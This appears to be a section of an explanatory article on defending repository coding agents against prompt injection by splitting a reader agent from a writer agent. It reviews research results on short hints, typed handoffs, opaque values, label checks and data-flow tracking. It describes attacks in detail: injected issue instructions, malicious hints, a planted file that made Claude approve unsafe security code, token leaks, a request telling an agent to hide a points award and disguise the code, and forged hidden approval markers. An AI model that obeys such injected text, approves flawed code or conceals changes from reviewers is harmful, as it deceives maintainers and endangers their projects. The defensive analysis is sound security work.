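Splitting OpenSSH into two processes added a few milliseconds to a login. A second agent adds more overhead because it has to run a language model on its own input. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) found in *Twin Agent* that their two-agent design cost about twice as much per task as a single agent. A project avoids most of this expense if its writer is a script. GitHub's safe outputs use scripts for the writes, but the default detection step still requires an extra model run.

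Willison called his own pattern "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use. GitHub says that keeping secrets away from coding agents involves a trade-off between security and usefulness, because the agents need compilers, scripts and much of the machine's file system to do their work. Its solution gives the agent a mostly read-only view of the machine and hides selected folders.

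Separation has its largest drawback when the writing agent needs the third-party text to do its job. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that fixes bugs from a list of open issues. Under strict separation, the agent that edits the code can't read the issues, so it has to guess what is broken, which is hopeless in a repository with thousands of files.

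Hu and colleagues tested this separation on 232 debugging tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. They added instructions to each issue telling the agent to create or delete a file. An undefended agent using GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and followed 97.0% of the attacks. When the reader and writer were strictly separated and the reader could send nothing to the writer, no attack succeeded, but the agent fixed no bugs.

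CaMeL lost less performance in a test on tasks that used tools such as email and banking. It blocked every attack and completed 30.9% of the tasks, compared with 61.9% for an undefended agent. Hu and colleagues had cut the number of retries CaMeL allows, and they note that its developers reported a completion rate of about 35%.

Hu and colleagues' own design relaxes the separation by letting the reader, which sees the issue, send the writer hints of up to 100 characters as it works. The writer fixed 62.5% of the bugs, slightly more than the undefended agent, and followed none of the original attacks. The researchers then wrote attacks to pass through the hints, and the writer carried out the attacker's instruction in 11 of the 232 tasks.

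## What may pass from the reader to the writer

Even when only the writer holds the write tools, how much a stranger can do with them depends on what the reader passes to it. The handoff that carries useful facts from a bug report can also carry attacks hidden in the report. In Hu and colleagues' debugging tests, a separated agent with no handoff was safe but useless, while short hints made it useful but let a few attacks through.

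Let H again be the set of handoffs that the project's checks accept. A stranger who controls the reader can choose any one of them, so the amount the stranger can send is

**log₂ |H| bits**

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible handoffs. The text figures below assume the 95 printable characters on a basic English keyboard.

| Handoff | Example | What a hijacked reader can send the writer |
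|---|---|---|
| Free text | A draft comment of 1,000 characters | About 6,570 bits |
| Structured text with a free field | A record with a 500-character summary | About 3,285 bits, plus the other fields |
| Short free text | A hint of 100 characters | About 657 bits |
| Fixed types | Up to three of 20 labels | About 10 bits |
| Fixed types | Approve or don't approve | 1 bit |
| Opaque value | A summary that the writer can post but not read | Nothing, though the summary itself can be any length |

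The number of bits that pass from the reader to the writer measures how much choice the stranger who wrote the text has, but not how much harm a choice can do. A thousand characters in an internal log may be harmless, while one bit may be enough to make the writer merge a pull request.

### Free text and free fields

A free-text handoff can contain a complete prompt injection. If the writer is a model, it then reads the attacker's words one step later than a combined agent would, and they appear to come from the reader instead of a third party.

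Dividing the text into named fields does not by itself keep out injected instructions, because a field called "summary" still accepts any sentence. In Cheng and Tsao's email test, injected content leaked into 63.7% of the reader's JSON summaries. That figure is rough because it apparently comes from their pattern-matching script, which searched for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and typical injection phrases. The script would miss a reworded instruction and could flag a harmless address.

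Even so, none of the attacks made the writer send an unauthorised email. Cheng and Tsao think this is because the summary removes the persuasive story around an instruction. They also warn that the defence would weaken if attackers learned to write instructions that survive summarising. So the protection still depends partly on how a model reacts to an attacker's words, which separating the reader from the writer was supposed to prevent.

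### Short hints

Hu and colleagues let the reader send the writer free-text hints, but keep them very short. In their experience, an attack on one of the strongest models needs a long text, while the next step in a bug fix may need only a few words. The reader can see what the writer has done so far, so it sends only what the writer is missing. The software cuts off or blocks hints that are too long, and a separate model screens each one for injections. The writer's instructions also tell it to treat hints as background information.

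To test this, the researchers had a model refine malicious hints over 100 rounds, then added text to each bug report telling the reader to copy one of these hints to the writer. The reader always copied the hint, but in a single-step test the writer never followed it. Across 232 complete debugging tasks, however, malicious hints got past the screening model in 57, and in 11 of those the writer eventually did what the attacker wanted.

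The researchers reran the 11 tasks five times each and saw no further successful attacks, so they attribute the earlier ones to chance. This is not very reassuring, because if the true success rate were still 4.7%, all 55 attempts would fail about 7% of the time. Even if the attacks did succeed by chance, an attacker could try again by opening another issue.

Developers can adjust the limit on hint length. When Hu and colleagues raised it from 50 to 200 characters, the agent completed more tasks, but the writer became easier to attack. With a 200-character limit, the agent completed 62.9% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 61.9% without a defence, and the attack success rate fell from 41.5% to 0.1%. These attacks were ready-made, not written for this design. Although task completion rose slightly overall, it fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on tasks that used Slack, the workplace chat service. Hu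 and colleagues claim no formal guarantee.

### Numbers, yes-or-no answers and fixed choices

Jacob and colleagues ban free text from the handoff. Their method, type-directed privilege separation, lets the reader send the writer only four types of data: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no answers, and choices from a list the developers wrote in advance. The reader can combine several of these in one handoff, and the developers keep each list short. They argue that an instruction needs words chosen by the attacker, which none of these types can hold.

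However, a whole number with no upper limit can encode a text of any length. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent this kind of decoding, but they do not limit the size of whole numbers. The writer's model would have to decode the number without being asked to, which seems unlikely. Developers can still rule this out by giving every number a realistic range, for example by rejecting a line number that does not exist in the file.

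Their bug-fixing agent shows how much a typed handoff can express:

1. The reader studies the bug report and explores a copy of the repository. It returns one of 52 kinds of bug, one of three sizes of repair, and a short list of code regions. Each region consists of a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as the suspected location of the bug.
2. Ordinary software replaces each file number with a path from a list it made before the run. A hijacked reader therefore can't create a file whose name is an instruction and pass that name on.
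3. A planning agent, which sees the handoff but not the bug report, writes three repair plans in plain English.
4. A judge model, which has access to the report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
5. The writer receives the handoff and the chosen plan, and repairs a clean copy of the repository.

The plans can be in English because the planning agent never saw the third-party text. The clean copy prevents the problem in OpenAI's duplicate finder, where separating the two runs failed because the first could leave an instruction file for the second.

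The researchers built two other agents in the same way. The table compares each with an undefended version.

| Agent | What the reader may pass on | Tasks completed: undefended, separated | Attacks that succeeded: undefended, separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Meeting scheduling | Time slots from a fixed list, and an opaque description | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
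| Bug fixing | Kind of bug, size of repair, code regions | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

The first two agents lost no performance, because a rating or a time slot contains nearly everything the writer needs. The bug-fixing agent, which used GPT-5.2 and was tested on 180 real bugs, solved about a third fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the explanations in bug reports, which a list of line numbers can't convey. The loss might be larger in everyday use, because they removed feature requests from the test, and a missing feature often has no faulty line to point to.

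Fixed types give a firmer guarantee than 100-character hints, but they result in fewer bug fixes and take more work to set up. The researchers needed considerable testing to settle on the bug-fixing handoff, and a different task would need a different one.

Fixed types don't prevent the reader from passing false information. A hijacked reader could still report working code to the writer as faulty. Jacob and colleagues accept this limit and treat such deception as a separate problem from prompt injection. Some designs can reduce it. Their shopping agent uses the median score across all of a product's reviews, so one malicious review has little effect, although many would still move the median.

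### Values the writer can move but not read

The writer can pass along an opaque value by name but can't read it, like the variables in Willison's Dual LLM pattern. In the scheduling agent, the meeting's description is an opaque value. The software copies it into the calendar, but the model that chooses the next action never reads it, so instructions in the description can't affect that choice.

The contents can still cause harm where they end up, as GitHub's official template for summarising new issues shows. A model wrote the summary, and a script posted it as a comment without any other model reading it. But the script pasted the summary directly into a shell command. Wang and colleagues explain that a single quotation mark in the summary could end the quoted text, and the shell would then treat the rest as commands. A stranger who could influence the wording of a one-paragraph summary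 might therefore have been able to run code in a job whose token could write to issues. GitHub's repair passes the summary to the command as a separate value.

Data-flow tracking addresses this by following a value after the handoff and checking each place it goes. CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system, does this for every step of a plan. FIDES (Costa et al., 2025) uses information-flow control, an older security technique that labels each piece of data and limits what software may do with it based on that label. In the calendar project, a rule might allow text from an issue to appear in a comment on the same issue, but never in a shell command or a release announcement.

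The text can be long and hostile without gaining access to a forbidden tool, but someone has to write the rules, and a permitted comment can still be false. Hu and colleagues also argue that systems like CaMeL, which plan before reading any untrusted text, are a poor fit for debugging, where each test result may change the next step. They measured a low completion rate for CaMeL, but this result calls for some caution because they were testing a rival to their own design. According to Jacob and colleagues, the FIDES paper suggests that yes-or-no answers and fixed choices could safely return to the planner, but it doesn't develop or test the idea.

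### The Codex labeller

In the labelling workflow from OpenAI's Codex repository, one job has a model propose labels and a second job applies them. In Wang and colleagues' simplified version, the second job takes the issue's number from GitHub's event record, so a stranger can't redirect the labels to someone else's issue. But its script tries to apply every label in the model's answer, with no list of permitted labels and no limit on how many it will add.

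Suppose the maintainers add a check that accepts at most three different labels from a list of 20, and ignores their order. The number of possible outcomes is the number of ways to choose none, one, two or three labels:

**1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351**

A stranger who completely controls the model can now choose among only 1,351 outcomes, or about 10 bits. Without the check, the answer could be any text the model can produce, and the maintainers would have to work out what their script would do with any such text.

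With the check, the maintainers can review what each of the 20 labels causes. A project might start an agent only after a maintainer has applied a particular label, which Wang and colleagues count as a valid guard. If that label is among the 20, a stranger who influences the labeller could get past the guard, so the maintainers should leave it off the list.

A check also has to cover every field in the model's answer. Google's official Gemini CLI example for triaging issues validated the labels, but it took the issue number from the model's answer without confirming that the number belonged to an issue under triage. One malicious issue could change the labels on a different issue or on a pull request. Wang and colleagues found more than 100 workflows that had adopted this example or a close variant. Projects that copied it before Google fixed it have to apply the fix themselves.

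In 419 of the 496 exploitable workflows that Wang and colleagues found, a stranger can influence a later script through a model's answer. In 26 of these, the stranger can also influence an agent that has its own tools. In the other 393, the script carries out the write, so removing the model's tools would not prevent it.

Existing scanners are bad at finding this. Wang and colleagues compared their detector with four others, which each found between 66 and 78 of the 496 cases. None of the four tracked a stranger's text through the model's answer and into a script. The comparison favours the new detector, because its developers confirmed only cases it had reported. It still suggests that maintainers should check by hand what happens to the model's answer, even after a clean scan.

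A narrow handoff also slows the theft of secrets but does not prevent it. If the reader could see a 160-bit key, it could in principle encode the key in the public labels of 16 issues. The attack would be awkward, and keeping the key off the reader's machine prevents it.

### A verdict is a write

A reviewer's verdict changes what happens to the code. A maintainer or a script may merge a pull request because of a favourable review. The verdict therefore counts as one of the agent's writes, even when it is one word in a comment.

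In one attack, a planted instruction file made Claude approve an unsafe comparison in security code. Claude used its commenting tool as intended and accessed no secrets. Isbarov and colleagues note that restricting tools can't help here, because the attack succeeds through the reviewer's failure to report a flaw rather than through any action it takes.

In a comparison on GitHub that left out Cline and the attack that runs up the bill, seven of the nine models tested followed planted instruction files. Three of them (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash) changed their verdict even without such a file. Only one of the nine, GPT-4o mini, leaked a token in response to ordinary text. On Hugging Face, however, ordinary text made Claude leak a token in all five runs but change its verdict in only one. These tests therefore don't settle whether it is easier to influence a verdict than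 to steal a credential, though a false claim that someone else has already checked the code looks less suspicious than a request for a password.

Restricting the reader's output to fixed types does not stop an attacker from making it return a false answer. "No problems found" is valid in any sensible format, and a yes-or-no approval takes only one bit. If that bit is enough to allow a merge, an attacker who has written a flawed change only needs the reviewer to approve it.

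A project can instead decide what each answer is allowed to cause. For example, a reported problem could put a pull request on hold for a maintainer, while a clean report has no effect. A stranger who silences the reviewer is then in the same position as if the project had no automated reviewer, and one who makes it report false problems only delays their own pull request. The drawback is that the agent can never approve anything by itself. The maintainer must also avoid treating a clean report as evidence of safety, which is harder than changing a setting.

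### When the output is a code patch

A patch is free text of almost any length, and the project's developers intend to run it. No list of permitted values could cover every repair a project might need, but developers can still choose which agent writes the patch.

In Jacob and colleagues' design, the writer produces the patch after seeing only the typed handoff and a plan based on it. A stranger can influence where the writer looks and what kind of bug it looks for, but can't dictate any of the code. Jacob and colleagues call the resulting patch safe, and it is in the sense that no injected instruction reached the writer, but it could still be harmful. For instance, a hijacked reader might classify a correct permission check as faulty conditional logic, and the writer might then weaken the check while trying to repair it. Jacob and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

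Alternatively, the reader writes the patch and a script opens a pull request with it. This lets the agent use the whole bug report, but a stranger may be able to influence every line of the patch. Software can still reject a patch that is too large or that changes workflow files, instruction files or anything else outside the expected folders. It can also run the tests on a machine with no credentials. These checks would probably catch many of the attacks in the debugging experiments, which told the agent to create or delete an unrelated file. They are much less likely to catch a subtle flaw in the file the agent was supposed to change.

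Nakibly and Babo found an even harder case on GitHub. A small game bot on Discord, a chat service, filed its users' feature requests as GitHub issues, and the bot's owner had a coding agent implement them. One user asked for a new command that would also award that user a million points each time anyone ran it. In the request, the user told the agent to keep the award secret during review and suggested disguising the code.

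A coding agent is supposed to build what the request describes, so it can't treat the whole request as data to ignore. A typed handoff would have removed the secret condition, but it would also have removed the description of the command. The patch therefore needs a reviewer who compares the changed lines with what the project needs. That reviewer is usually a person, because a second agent that reads the same request could be misled in the same way. Until someone has read the patch, it should stay on a separate branch with no access to release credentials.

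### Hidden comments between a project's own agents

Some projects' agents coordinate by leaving each other markers in hidden comments in public discussion threads. Nakibly and Babo found 1,519 of these markers in 178 repositories. An agent may use one to claim an issue so that other agents skip it, to pass on unfinished work, or to record its progress. The practice grew fivefold in four months, though five repositories account for 56% of the markers.

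Public markers are weaker than any of the handoffs above, because anyone who can comment can write one. A stranger can skip the reader and post a message in the same format, whereas a separated reader and writer would force the stranger to hijack the reader first and then send only what the checks accept.

In some projects a model reads the markers, while in others a script searches for a fixed pattern and, for example, sends the issue to a particular coding agent. Forging a marker for a script requires no prompt injection, because no model reads it. The most worrying are the 47 markers, across ten projects, that record an approval or a bypassed check. If a later job relies on such a marker, a stranger who copies it could supply the approval.

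There is no evidence that this is already common. Nearly half of the markers appear in comments, but none of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo identified was in a comment, although their coverage of comments was limited.

GitHub records which account posted each comment, so a script can accept markers only from the project's own bot. This works as long as strangers can't influence what the bot posts. If a combined agent uses the same account to answer issues, a stranger might get it to include a marker in its reply, and the script would accept the forged marker. Projects can avoid this by passing these messages between jobs as files or job outputs, which a commenter cannot write to directly.
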